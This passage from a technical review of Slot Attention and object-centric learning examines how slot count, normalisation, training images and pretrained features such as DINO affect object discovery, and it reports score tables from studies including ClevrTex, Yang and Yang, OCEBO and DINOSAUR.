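The number of slots mattered less when models were trained on a different task. Zimmermann and colleagues used MultiShapeNet, a dataset of synthetic scenes shown from three camera positions, and trained some models to predict how a scene looks from another position instead of reconstructing the input image. These models kept finding whole objects over a wide range of slot numbers, and recall fell noticeably only at 48 slots, when five would have been enough. Slot Attention and a different architecture behaved almost identically on this task, so the task was probably the reason. Zimmermann and colleagues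 suggest that splitting an object brings no advantage here, because all its parts are always shown from the same angle. This explanation seems incomplete, since two separate stationary objects also go through the same camera changes.

Users can also specify the level of detail directly. A video version of Slot Attention split objects less often when it received a box around each object in the first frame, but in that case a person has already decided what the objects are.

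### More objects at test time than in training

A model must also handle scenes that contain more objects than its training images did. Krimmel and colleagues found that how well it does so depends partly on how the grouping module normalises its updates. As noted earlier, the standard weighted mean does not reflect how much of the image a slot has taken. Suppose two slots share an object of 100 identical patches equally. Each receives the same mean that a single slot with the whole object would receive, so the update does not show that the object is split. If the module instead adds up the weighted patches and divides by the number of patches in the whole image, each slot receives a vector half as long as the single slot would, and the network can learn to respond to the difference. This may explain why the change helps, but the experiments measure only its effect on the scores.

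Krimmel and colleagues first trained on CLEVR6 with seven slots. At test time, standard Slot Attention got worse with more than nine slots. The version with the scaled sum stayed stable, as did a version that learns its scaling during training, a form of batch normalisation. Surplus slots look less harmless here than in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, perhaps because the models in that study had trained with more slots.

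They made the same comparison on MOVi scenes with up to 23 objects, giving every model 24 slots at test time. The table shows the median FG-ARI.

| Training images and slots | Weighted mean | Scaled sum | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 objects, 11 slots | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Up to 6 objects, 11 slots | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Up to 6 objects, 7 slots | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The new normalisations add between 0.06 and 0.08. Training with seven slots instead of eleven on the same images adds slightly more. The maximum number of objects in the training images hardly matters when the number of slots is fixed at eleven. Models trained with seven slots on the simpler scenes therefore did best on the most crowded scenes.

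Krimmel and colleagues suggest that when there are fewer slots, fewer stay unoccupied during training, so each slot has to hold more. If unoccupied slots were the whole explanation, eleven slots should have worked clearly better on scenes with up to ten objects than on scenes with up to six, but the difference was about 0.01. With the background included, no median ARI exceeded 0.30.

### Choosing the number from the image

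Several recent methods start with more slots than most images need and remove or combine some of them for each image. Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, select slots by how concentrated their attention is. Each patch has a winner, the slot with the largest share of it. If aᵢₖ is slot k's share of patch i, the quality of the slot is

Qₖ = (sum of aᵢₖ over the patches that slot k wins) / (sum of aᵢₖ over all patches).

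A slot that holds 0.9 of each of ten patches it wins, and 0.1 of each of ten others, has a quality of 9/10. A slot that holds 0.5 of each of ten patches it wins, and 0.25 of each of twenty others, has a quality of 5/10. During training, QASA selects slots in order of quality, skipping any whose attention falls mostly on patches already covered. It stops when the selected slots cover 80% of the patches, and only these slots are used in the reconstruction. At test time all slots compete, and some win few patches or none.

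Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, merge slots instead. They measure how much two slots k and l overlap:

overlap = Σᵢ aᵢₖ aᵢₗ / Σᵢ (aᵢₖ + aᵢₗ − aᵢₖ aᵢₗ).

The method merges the two slots with the greatest overlap, averaging their vectors weighted by each slot's total attention, and repeats this until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold. Merging begins only after the slots have stabilised in training.

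The table compares both methods with DINOSAUR and SPOT, which have a fixed number of slots. SPOT is similar to DINOSAUR but trains in two stages, with masks from the first stage guiding the second. The scores are mBO for individual objects, in per cent.

| Model | COCO | Pascal VOC | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 32.3 | 44.0 | 42.4 | not reported |
| DINOSAUR with merging | 32.9 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 39.6 |
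| SPOT | 35.0 | 48.3 | 47.3 | 40.1 |
| SPOT with merging | 34.8 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 41.4 |
| QASA | 36.7 | 49.7 | 46.9 | 39.1 |

QASA beats SPOT, on which it builds, by 1.7 and 1.4 points on the photographs but does slightly worse on the synthetic images. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the worse result to the narrower range of object counts in MOVi, where a well-chosen fixed number of slots suits most images. In their ablation on COCO, most of the gain from selecting slots makes up for the harm done by surplus ones. With 33 slots and no selection, the score was 25.5. Requiring the chosen slots to cover the image left it at 25.3, adding the quality criterion raised it to 35.0, and skipping redundant slots brought it to 36.7.

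Merging helps DINOSAUR more than SPOT, and on COCO its effect is small for both. Using fewer slots doesn't fully explain the improvement. When Chatzisavvas and colleagues switched off the surplus slots on Pascal VOC without combining their contents, the class version of mBO was 51.15, almost the same as DINOSAUR's 51.2, whereas merging raised it to 55.3.

Both formulas measure only how slots share patches. If two slots split a mug down the middle and each fully holds the patches in its half, both have a quality of 1 and their overlap is 0, so neither formula detects a problem. If each slot instead holds half of every patch, the overlap is 1/3, the highest value two slots can reach, and merging is likely. Merging can therefore reunite an object whose patches the slots share, but not one that they have divided cleanly. The stripes in the failed Tetrominoes run could have scored well on both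 formulas.

Neither criterion is learned. Training produces the attention maps, but the designers wrote the formulas for deciding which slots are superfluous. Ouyang and colleagues also set the thresholds by hand, and set the maximum number of slots for photographs to the largest number of annotated masks in any image, plus one for the background. Chatzisavvas and colleagues calculate their threshold from the overlaps that occur in training, but they chose how to calculate it separately for each dataset and still began with 7 to 25 slots, depending on the dataset. A simpler method in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) removes slots whose average attention is close to zero after training, which again leaves an object in pieces if it was cleanly divided between slots. QASA and slot merging give similar scores over a wide range of thresholds,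 so their results depend more on the kind of criterion than on the exact threshold.

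## How colour, texture and shape in the training images decide success or failure

Researchers can keep a network's design fixed, including its decoder and number of slots, and change the images instead. Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht gave CLEVR's plain solids realistic surfaces in *ClevrTex* (2021). Yang and Yang did the opposite, simplifying photographs until they resembled synthetic scenes.

### Adding texture to CLEVR

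A ClevrTex image has the same layout as a CLEVR image, with three to ten solids on a backdrop. For each solid and the backdrop, the rendering program picks one of 60 materials, such as brick, rock, fabric or forest floor. It also shifts points on the solid's surface to suit the material, which makes the surface uneven and sometimes creates holes. The solids are cubes, spheres, cylinders and monkey heads, the last of which have a more complicated outline.

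Karazija and colleagues trained ten models on both datasets. The table shows the scores of five of them in per cent, averaged over three runs. Mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) is the average overlap between each annotated region, including the background, and the one predicted mask paired with it.

| Model | FG-ARI, CLEVR | FG-ARI, ClevrTex | mIoU, CLEVR | mIoU, ClevrTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
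| Slot Attention | 95.9 | 62.4 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| IODINE | 93.8 | 59.5 | 45.1 | 29.2 |
| MONet | 54.5 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 |
| GNM | 65.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 42.3 |
| SPAIR* | 77.1 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 0.0 |

Unlike the other three, GNM and SPAIR* cut rectangular windows out of the image and describe what each window contains, so an object has to fit into a compact area.

Slot Attention, IODINE and MONet lost about a third of their FG-ARI between CLEVR and ClevrTex. MONet's loss is hard to measure exactly, because its CLEVR score varied a lot between runs and was far below the 0.962 that Greff and colleagues reported for CLEVR6. On ClevrTex, these models mostly grouped areas of consistent colour, which occasionally coincided with an object made of a simple material. SPAIR* had the best mIoU on CLEVR but labelled everything in ClevrTex as background.

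GNM had the highest mIoU on ClevrTex, although its reconstruction error was more than twice that of MONet, which had the lowest error. Karazija and colleagues suggest that a model may group better by ignoring texture than by trying to represent it. Papa and colleagues found a similar mismatch between reconstruction and grouping when they restyled objects with brushstrokes.

Two variants of the dataset, one with textured solids on a plain backdrop and the other with plain solids on a textured backdrop, help separate the effects of texture in each place. IODINE's FG-ARI was 54.3 with textured solids and 75.3 with a textured backdrop. Slot Attention scored 89.8 with a textured backdrop, not far below its score on CLEVR. (Its published scores for textured solids are identical to those of SPAIR* on every measure, which may be a copying error.) MONet did slightly better with textured solids than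 with a textured backdrop, so textured solids aren't harder for every model.

Karazija and colleagues also tested the ClevrTex-trained models on new kinds of images. In one test set, the solids had 25 new materials and four new shapes, including a teapot. FG-ARI fell by only four to six points for Slot Attention, IODINE and MONet, so these models had learned a way of grouping that carried over to new surfaces, rather than simply memorising the training materials. However, their grouping still tended to follow colour instead of objects.

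In another test set, every surface in a scene has the same material, and only light, shadow and perspective reveal the objects. MONet's FG-ARI fell from 36.7 to 12.4 and IODINE's from 59.5 to 36.3. Models often put the lighter and darker parts of a scene into different slots. Slot Attention's FG-ARI fell only to 57.5, but its mIoU was 19.8. Dividing the image partly by position could produce this combination of scores, because FG-ARI ignores the background.

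### Seven measures of difficulty

Photographs differ from CLEVR in many ways at once, so a failure on photographs doesn't show which difference caused it. To separate the possible causes, *Promising or Elusive?* (Yang and Yang, 2022) measured four properties of the objects in each image. Yang and Yang later added three measures for backgrounds.

The measures for objects are:

- **Colour gradient within an object.** This is the average change in brightness from one pixel to the next, leaving out the object's border. A plain, evenly lit surface scores close to 0.
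- **Shape concavity.** This is 1 minus the object's area divided by the area of its convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would form if stretched around it. An L made of three unit squares has a hull with an area of 3.5, so its concavity is 1 − 3/3.5 ≈ 0.14.
- **Colour similarity between objects.** If d is the average distance between the objects' mean colours, the similarity is 1 − d/(255√3), where 255√3 is the distance between black and white. A pure red object and a pure blue one have a similarity of 0.18. For two greys with brightness values of 100 and 150, it is 0.80.
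- **Size variation between objects.** This is the average difference between the diagonals of the boxes that enclose the objects. The 2022 version compares only the lengths of the diagonals. The later version treats them as vectors, so a tall box and a wide box count as different even if their diagonals are equally long.

The measures for backgrounds are:

- **Background colour gradient.** This is the first measure applied to the background instead of an object.
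- **Colour similarity between background and objects.** A matching algorithm pairs background pixels with object pixels so that the paired colours differ as much as possible overall. The measure is high if the paired colours are still similar.
- **Background shape irregularity.** For each region that the background surrounds, this is 1 − C/A, where A is the region's area and C is the area of the largest convex shape that fits inside. The measure averages these values over all such regions.

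Yang and Yang chose the object measures from more than ten candidates because these separated synthetic from real images most clearly. This is reasonable, since a property that hardly differs between the two kinds of image is unlikely to explain why models fail on only one. However, none of the measures deals directly with occlusion, which Yang and Yang describe as severe in their real datasets and minor or absent in the synthetic ones.

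### Synthetic objects, real objects and real backgrounds

Yang and Yang trained MONet, IODINE, Slot Attention and AIR from scratch on synthetic and real images. AIR ("Attend, Infer, Repeat") is a 2016 model that describes each object by its position, size and appearance inside a rectangular box. The synthetic images came from dSprites, Tetris and CLEVR. The real ones came from YCB (household items used in robotics research), ScanNet (rooms) and COCO.

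All images measured 128 by 128 pixels and contained two to six objects, and each dataset had about 10,000 training images. Image size, object count and the number of training images therefore can't explain differences in the scores. Yang and Yang first painted everything outside the annotated objects black in the synthetic and real images, which removed the problem of the background.

Their main score is average precision (AP). Here, a predicted mask counts as correct if its overlap with an annotated object is above 0.5. The table gives AP in per cent, averaged over three runs.

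| Model | dSprites | Tetris | CLEVR | YCB | ScanNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 45.4 | 25.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| MONet | 69.7 | 85.9 | 39.0 | 3.1 | 24.8 | 11.8 |
| IODINE | 92.9 | 52.2 | 82.8 | 1.8 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Slot Attention | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Mask R-CNN (trained with labels) | 98.4 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 62.9 | 41.4 | 46.0 |

Slot Attention scored above 90 on every synthetic dataset and below 10 on every real one. AP is a strict score that gives no credit to a model that splits each object into two equal halves, so a score near zero doesn't mean the masks are random. The published scores for AIR and MONet are generous, because Yang and Yang used the annotations to pick the stage of training with the highest AP. Unfavourable settings therefore don't explain those two models' low scores.

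Mask R-CNN learns from human-drawn outlines, and it started from weights pretrained on COCO. Its results show that these small pictures contain enough information for a network trained with labels to find many of the objects.

When Yang and Yang restored the backgrounds, IODINE and Slot Attention still scored 89.0 and 92.6 on CLEVR, but neither scored above 1.8 on the three real datasets. Restoring the backgrounds also lowered Mask R-CNN's score on COCO from 46.0 to 11.3.

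### Editing photographs one property at a time

To find out which differences matter, Yang and Yang edited the real objects on black backgrounds and trained every model again from scratch. They made four edits, each aimed at one of the measures for objects:

- **Uniform colour:** they filled each object with its own average colour.
- **Convex shape:** they extended each object to its convex hull and filled the gaps with shifted copies of its own pixels.
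- **Distinctive textures:** they replaced the objects' surfaces with textures from a database, chosen to make the objects in an image look clearly different from one another.
- **Equal size:** they enlarged or shrank the objects until their enclosing boxes had similar diagonals.

The table gives AP on COCO. In edits that combine uniform colour with distinctive textures, each object has the average colour of its new texture.

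| Edit | AIR | MONet | IODINE | Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Convex shape | 3.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Equal size | 12.9 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Uniform colour | 2.9 | 34.5 | 42.8 | 7.2 |
| Distinctive textures | 7.4 | 80.0 | 40.8 | 31.8 |
| Distinctive textures and equal size | 25.3 | 88.2 | 53.3 | 34.5 |
| All four | 36.4 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 83.7 |

Editing colour and texture made the largest difference for MONet, IODINE and Slot Attention. On YCB, for example, uniform colour raised IODINE's score from 1.8 to 76.8, and distinctive textures raised MONet's from 3.1 to 86.5. Changing only shape or size usually helped much less, but equal sizes helped AIR more than any other single edit did.

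The models also differed in which colour edit helped them most. On YCB and ScanNet, MONet scored far higher than IODINE when objects had distinctive textures, but IODINE scored higher when each object had a single colour. MONet evidently had little difficulty with patterned objects if their neighbours looked different enough, which fits the suggestion by Papa and colleagues that its masks can follow complicated patterns. The result therefore depends on both the images and the architecture.

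Yang and Yang conclude that with all four edits, the models perform as well as they do on the synthetic datasets. The individual scores only partly support this.

| Model | Lowest and highest AP on synthetic datasets | YCB, all four edits | ScanNet, all four edits | COCO, all four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 25.2–46.4 | 24.8 | 10.0 | 36.4 |
| MONet | 39.0–85.9 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 76.2 |
| IODINE | 52.2–92.9 | 72.4 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
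| Slot Attention | 91.7–94.3 | 92.0 | 62.7 | 83.7 |

MONet and IODINE reach the range of their scores on synthetic images on all three datasets. Slot Attention does so on YCB but falls well short on ScanNet, where its scores have a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. AIR also falls short on ScanNet.

Other results are equally uncertain. MONet scored 55.1 on YCB with uniform colours, but only 9.1 when the objects were also convex, even though convex shapes should make the task easier. On all three datasets, it also did worse with all four edits than with distinctive textures alone. Slot Attention's average scores on ScanNet are the same for uniform colours as for the unedited images, possibly because of an error in the table. The general pattern is clear enough, but three runs are too few to draw conclusions from small differences.

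Yang and Yang made similar edits to the backgrounds of real images and ran IODINE and Slot Attention on them. Giving each COCO background a single colour raised the share of images with a correct background mask from 10% to 98% for IODINE, and from almost zero to nearly 100% for Slot Attention. But the AP for the objects was still only 1.7 for IODINE and 8.2 for Slot Attention. A plain background helps a model separate the objects from the background, but the model must still separate the objects from one another. Making the outlines of the background more regular hardly helped. Across all the background edits on the three real datasets, the highest AP was 19.8, for Slot Attention on YCB with a distinctive background texture.

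### What the edits can establish

All of these edits depend on the annotated outlines. Yang and Yang's program needs them to identify which pixels belong to an object before it can give that object one colour, so the edit adds the correct grouping to the image in a form that is easy to detect. Suppose a photograph shows a striped mug in front of a patterned box. Before the edit, most colour edges lie inside the objects, along the stripes and the pattern. Afterwards, only the outlines of the mug and the box remain.

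A simple program that joined neighbouring pixels of identical colour would find almost every object in such an image without any learning. It would fail only where something cuts an object in two or where touching objects have the same colour. A high score on the edited images therefore shows that a network can use colour to find objects when each object has been given a single colour, but not that it would have learned to recognise mugs and boxes if the original surfaces had been somewhat simpler.

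The edits that helped most, uniform colours and distinctive textures, make objects' outlines much easier to see. Part of their effect may come from the information they add about the correct answer, not only from the complexity they remove. Changing an object's shape or size also uses the annotation, but it leaves the patterns inside the object and doesn't make its surface contrast with its neighbours.

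A control experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers could paint uniform colour over regions that cut across objects, such as the left half of a mug together with part of the box beside it, and train the same models on these images. If the slots followed the painted regions, uniform colour would be enough to produce groups, whether or not the regions matched objects. Yang and Yang's edits always follow the annotated outlines, so they can't test this.

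Slot Attention scored only 7.2 on COCO images edited to show uniformly coloured objects on a black background, even though the simple program would have found most of the objects. This is possibly because averaging a patterned surface often gives a dull brown or grey, so many objects end up with similar colours. Slot Attention compares features by degree of similarity and doesn't check whether two colours are identical. It scored 22.1 when the uniform colours were also distinctive, and 83.7 when the shapes and sizes were simpler as well. CLEVR and the other synthetic datasets already meet most of these conditions.

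ClevrTex supports the same interpretation without this circularity, because it removes a cue instead of adding one that reveals the correct answer. It replaces the solids' single colours with patterned materials. Most of the shapes remained simple, but the models grouped areas of similar colour and often broke up the solids. Together, the two studies suggest that the models' success on CLEVR depended on a bias towards uniform, distinctive and fairly simple regions, which happened to be the annotated objects. Neither study supports the view that the architectures had a general concept of an object that was just harder to apply in photographs.

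### Stronger biases or better evidence

Yang and Yang attribute the failures to a mismatch between the networks' biases and how real objects look. They recommend giving future networks more explicit "objectness biases", meaning built-in preferences that fit objects better than a preference for uniform colour. Some results support this. GNM's compact windows helped it on ClevrTex, and a spatial-locality prior from Chakravarthy and colleagues improved Slot Attention there without any change to the images.

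AIR shows that a more explicit bias isn't enough if it fits the objects badly. Its design assumes that every object occupies a box with a position and a size, which defines an object more explicitly than Slot Attention does. Yet AIR had the lowest score on four of the six datasets with black backgrounds, and it often covered one real object with several boxes.

A rival explanation is that a single still image contains too little evidence about which regions belong together. In a photograph of a person in a red jacket and blue jeans sitting on a blue sofa, the jeans match the sofa in colour, and nothing in the picture proves that they belong with the jacket. If the person stood up, the jacket and jeans would move together and the sofa would stay still. A large collection of photographs would show that jackets often appear with jeans, but also that cushions often appear with sofas and plates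 with tables. These patterns alone don't show which pairs form one object.

On this view, a better architecture could succeed on still images only if its designers supplied the missing information. Yang and Yang's recommendations partly fit this view, although they don't present it as an alternative to their own. They suggest object motion as an example of a more useful bias, which gives direct evidence about which pixels belong together. But a network given only separate photographs can't use motion. It needs video as well as a bias towards grouping things that move together.

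The number and content of the images may also contribute to the problem. Ten thousand images may be plenty for CLEVR, which has three shapes and eight colours, but far too few for the objects in COCO. Yang and Yang used the same number for a fair comparison, so they couldn't test whether more photographs would have helped. IODINE also grouped by colour on the much larger ImageNet, but most ImageNet pictures show one large object in the centre, and a model may learn little from them about separating several objects.

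Mask R-CNN's success doesn't settle the dispute, because it differs from the slot models in both architecture and training evidence. It is trained on outlines that show which pixels people consider one object, and the slot models are not. A better test would train a slot model on many still photographs, without labels or motion, and without a stronger built-in idea of what an object is.

### Learning from photographs without pretrained features

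A few early attempts on real images succeeded only in limited settings. Karazija and colleagues mention a version of AIR that located crockery on a table after training on simulated scenes, and GENESIS-V2, which was applied to recordings of a robot arm handling toys and small objects. These scenes are much less varied than those in COCO.

The closest result to the test described above comes from Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping*. They trained a slot model called OCEBO from scratch on up to 241,000 COCO photographs. To their knowledge, it was the first such model to be trained directly on real photographs without a network that had learned from other images. It uses ordinary Slot Attention with seven slots and a simple decoder, but it doesn't rebuild pixels. Training works as follows:

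1. The program makes two versions of each photograph by cropping it differently and changing properties such as colour and sharpness.
2. The slot model encodes one version, groups it into slots and uses them to predict a set of features for each image patch.
3. A second encoder, called the target encoder, computes features for the other version. Its weights are a slowly changing average of the slot model's own encoder weights.
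4. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and target features where the two versions show the same part of the photograph. The procedure also runs with the two versions swapped.

Since colours and crops change between the two versions, features that depend on an exact colour or position are poor predictors. Training therefore pushes the network towards more stable properties of a patch. The designers chose these changes, so they are an inductive bias too, but they don't directly define what an object is.

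At the start of training, the target encoder's features are almost meaningless, and a slot model that tries to predict them may divide every image into blocks or bands, like the stripes in the failed Tetrominoes run. Đukić and colleagues prevent this with a filter that ignores a patch unless the same patch in the other version of the image is among those with the most similar features. About 10% of patches pass the filter in the first round through the data, and about 70% pass later in training. Without the filter, the slots collapsed into blocks, and FG-ARI on MOVi-E fell from 54.8 to 27.7.

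OCEBO scored close to DINOSAUR, which uses features from a network pretrained on 142 million images. On Pascal VOC, OCEBO had an FG-ARI of 22.4 and an mBO of 34.4, compared with 24.0 and 37.2 for DINOSAUR. On EntitySeg, another set of photographs, OCEBO's FG-ARI was slightly higher (44.2 against 43.5), but its mBO was lower (16.0 against 19.4). Neither model had trained on these datasets. The scores are modest: giving every pixel in an image the same label yields an FG-ARI of about 50 on Pascal VOC, higher than either model's score.

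This result weakens the strict claim that still photographs contain too little evidence. OCEBO had no motion, labels or pretrained network, yet it found groups about as well as a model that depended on 142 million other images. The result also counts against the idea that the slot architecture is the main obstacle, because OCEBO uses the same grouping module as earlier models and differs mainly in its training target. Rebuilding pixels rewards a network for getting colours right, which may have been a large part of the problem on photographs. But Yang and Yang trained on far fewer images at a lower resolution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

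The choice of photographs also mattered. When Đukić and colleagues increased the number of COCO images from about 118,000 to 241,000, FG-ARI on MOVi-E rose from 54.8 to 66.8, although mBO fell by almost four points. Training on ImageNet instead gave an FG-ARI of only 46.0, even though ImageNet has more than five times as many images as the larger COCO set. They attribute this to ImageNet's simple scenes, which usually show a single prominent object.

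As of October 2026, no published slot model appears to have learned from scratch to find objects in varied still photographs by reconstructing their pixels. *FORLA* (2025) says that recent slot-attention work on complex real images relies entirely on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, and reconstructs features instead of pixels. OCEBO does not rely on a foundation model, but it also reconstructs features. The 2026 methods QASA and slot merging also build on models that use pretrained features for photographs.

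Better features haven't removed the concern about colour and texture. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that existing slot-attention methods still rely too heavily on such low-level properties to assign image areas to slots. They propose adding information about the meaning of the scene and report that this improves several leading slot models on simulated and real images.

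## Real photographs and features learned in advance

Most slot models that handle varied photographs now reconstruct a picture's features instead of the picture itself. These features come from another network that has already learned from a large collection of images. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first of these models, DINOSAUR, which was built from existing parts. If DINOSAUR's slots follow objects, the pretrained network may already have learned most of what is needed to find them.

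That network comes from DINO, a method for training on images without labels such as object outlines or category names. Two copies of a network receive different crops of the same photograph, and training makes one copy's summary of the image match the other's. The network is a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each.

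### How DINOSAUR works

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, DINOSAUR takes these steps:

1. The DINO network divides the photograph into 14 by 14 patches and describes each with 768 numbers. Its weights stay fixed, so training the slot model can't change these descriptions.
2. A small learned network transforms each description, and Slot Attention groups the patches. There are six slots for Pascal VOC and seven for COCO.
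3. A decoder uses the slots to predict the 768 numbers for every patch.
4. Training reduces the squared difference between the predictions y and the DINO features h, L = ‖y − h‖².

Seitzer and colleagues argue that a model trained on pixels can reduce its error quickly by matching colours, and so never learns to group by anything else. The earlier example of a mug and a book, each partly red and partly blue, shows the effect of changing the target. Suppose each slot must give the same description to every patch it covers. The table gives the lowest average squared error per patch when the target is colour (1 for red, 0 for blue) and when it is the two features that measure how much a patch belongs to the mug and to the book.

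| Target | One slot per object | One slot per colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mug and book features | 0.005 | 0.41 |

The slots compete in the same way in both rows, but the targets differ. Cutting both objects in half reconstructs colour perfectly but gives a large error when the target is the features. Dividing the image into mug and book reconstructs the features almost perfectly.

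Real DINO features also contain information about position and surface appearance. Seitzer and colleagues chose these features because they vary little within an object, so using them as the target is itself an inductive bias towards objects.

### Scores on simulated scenes

Seitzer and colleagues compared DINOSAUR against Slot Attention trained on pixels and against two simple baselines. One cuts every image into the same grid of rectangular blocks, and the other applies k-means clustering to each image's DINO features. All scores are percentages.

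| Method | FG-ARI, MOVi-C | mBO, MOVi-C | FG-ARI, MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular blocks | 43.8 | 27.5 | 45.4 |
| k-means on DINO features | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 |
| Slot Attention on pixels | 43.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.6 | 39.1 | 65.1 |

On these scenes of realistic scanned objects, Slot Attention trained on pixels is no better than a grid that ignores the image. DINOSAUR is far better than both on FG-ARI, but on MOVi-C its mBO is less than one point above that of k-means, which has no slots to train and no decoder. The DINO features evidently already make many objects easy to pick out, and DINOSAUR's main advantage there is that it better separates the pixels of different objects and keeps those of one object together.

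Two objects of the same kind rarely appear together in MOVi-C, so DINOSAUR could in principle separate objects there by recognising their kinds. To test this, Seitzer and colleagues ran a trained model on scenes with several copies of the same object. FG-ARI was 68.1, almost the same as on the original scenes. The model must have used something other than kind to separate the copies, probably their positions, which the DINO features also encode.

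### Single objects and whole categories

On photographs, a slot sometimes covers one object and sometimes every object of the same kind. The choice of decoder affects which happens more often.

Seitzer and colleagues tried two decoders. The simpler one is a small general-purpose network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works like the broadcast decoder but produces features instead of colours. The other, like SLATE's decoder, is a Transformer that predicts the patches row by row. It has no separate masks, so the team scored it using a map of how strongly it relies on each slot at each patch.

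The table gives mBO both for individual objects and for classes.

| Dataset and decoder | FG-ARI | Object mBO | Class mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, MLP | 24.6 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| VOC, Transformer | 24.8 | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| COCO, MLP | 40.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| COCO, Transformer | 34.1 | 31.6 | 39.7 |

Class mBO is seven to eight points higher than object mBO with the Transformer, but only one to three points higher with the MLP. In a photograph of two dogs, the Transformer version is more likely to put both in one slot. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that this is because the Transformer works from the whole image and has greater capacity.

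The idea of a reconstruction bottleneck fits this explanation. An MLP decoder that reconstructs two dogs from one slot must get both outlines from a single vector. A Transformer decoder that has already predicted the top of a dog can use it to predict that the patches below are also dog, so the slot may need to specify little more than the category. Both versions use the same features, photographs and grouping module, but switching from the MLP to the Transformer shifts what a slot represents from an individual dog towards dogs as a category.

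The Transformer can also be too powerful. When Seitzer and colleagues made it predict 784 small patches instead of 196 larger ones, it used only one or two slots for the whole image, and object mBO on COCO fell to 16.6. Reducing the target to 196 patches, with the same pretrained network, raised mBO to 32.0. Engelcke and colleagues saw a similar collapse in GENESIS.

Results also depend on the number of slots. On COCO, the model picked out individual objects best with nine to eleven slots and categories best with seven. Seitzer and colleagues chose six slots for VOC and seven for COCO partly because those numbers scored well, so the annotations influenced the choice even though training used no labels.

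### Pretrained features as input and as target

A slot model can use pretrained features as the input to its grouping module, as the target of its decoder, or both. Seitzer and colleagues tested these roles separately on COCO.

An initial experiment used a pretrained DINO network as the encoder but trained the decoder to reconstruct pixels. The slots divided the photographs into stripes, whether the encoder's weights stayed fixed or changed during training. The encoder's features contained information about objects, but reconstructing pixels did not sufficiently train the grouping module to use it.

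They then did the reverse, training an ordinary image network from scratch as the encoder and keeping the DINO features as the target. FG-ARI on COCO was 40.9, compared with 40.5 with a pretrained encoder, and object mBO was also nearly the same. The encoder had never been trained on other images, but it learned from the target which patches to represent similarly. But on MOVi-C, the encoder trained from scratch had a much lower mBO (29.1 against 38.6), so a pretrained encoder can still help.

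Both experiments suggest that information about objects reaches the slots mainly through the target. They do not show how the pretrained network acquired that information.

### What the pretraining contributes

DINO trains a network to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph. If one crop shows a dog's head and another shows its body, the network can match them by representing both as parts of a dog. This could explain why DINO's features vary little within an object.

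Seitzer and colleagues tested whether this kind of training is necessary by reconstructing features from networks pretrained on ImageNet with four different methods. DINO, MoCo-v3 and MSN match different views of an image, while MAE hides patches and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. The table shows results on COCO with an encoder trained from scratch and an MLP decoder.

| Source of target features | FG-ARI | Object mBO |
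|---|---|---|
| DINO | 40.9 | 27.9 |
| MoCo-v3 | 40.4 | 28.1 |
| MSN | 40.7 | 27.6 |
| MAE | 37.7 | 28.1 |

MAE does about as well as the others, and when it also supplied the encoder, its FG-ARI rose to 42.3, the highest of any source in this comparison. Useful features therefore don't require matching crops. MAE also shows that a network trained to predict pixels can learn features that a slot model can group. Predicting hidden parts of an image may reward a network for learning which parts go together in a way that copying visible pixels does not.

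The features also do not need to be good at identifying categories. Seitzer and colleagues sorted the regions that DINOSAUR found into 27 broad categories and measured their overlap with the annotation. With the Transformer decoder, DINO features scored 24.0 and MAE features 11.2, but their object mBO scores were close, at 31.6 and 30.2. A network pretrained with ImageNet's category labels had a lower object mBO, 26.3. Learning to name the main thing in a photograph apparently helps less with dividing a scene than learning without labels does.

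The pretrained network's architecture also affects the groups. With the same MLP decoder and DINO training, object mBO on COCO was 27.7 using features from a Vision Transformer and 22.9 using features from ResNet50, a convolutional network. The ResNet50 groups followed a mixture of content and position.

The contribution of the pretraining images is harder to isolate. In most ImageNet pictures, the photographer aimed the camera at one main object, so two crops of a picture often show the same object. Some of the information about objects could therefore come from how photographers framed the pictures. But OCEBO, which learned from crowded COCO photographs, found objects about as well as DINOSAUR, so pictures with one prominent object are not essential.

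A larger pretraining collection doesn't guarantee better groups either. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) replaced DINO with DINOv2, a later version trained on far more images. Object mBO on VOC fell from 48.1 to 43.0 for the slot model SPOT, and from 51.3 to 44.2 for the paper's extension of SPOT. DINOv2 also differs from DINO in its training method and patch size, so the images may not be the cause. A cleaner test of the images' effect would pretrain two copies of a network by the same method, one on ordinary scenes and the other on close-ups that never show a whole object, then give each set of features to identical slot models.

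### Grouping without learned parameters

If the features already separate objects, a simple grouping rule should recover them. Joy and colleagues tested this on VOC with the earlier worked example's version of Slot Attention, which has no learned parts.

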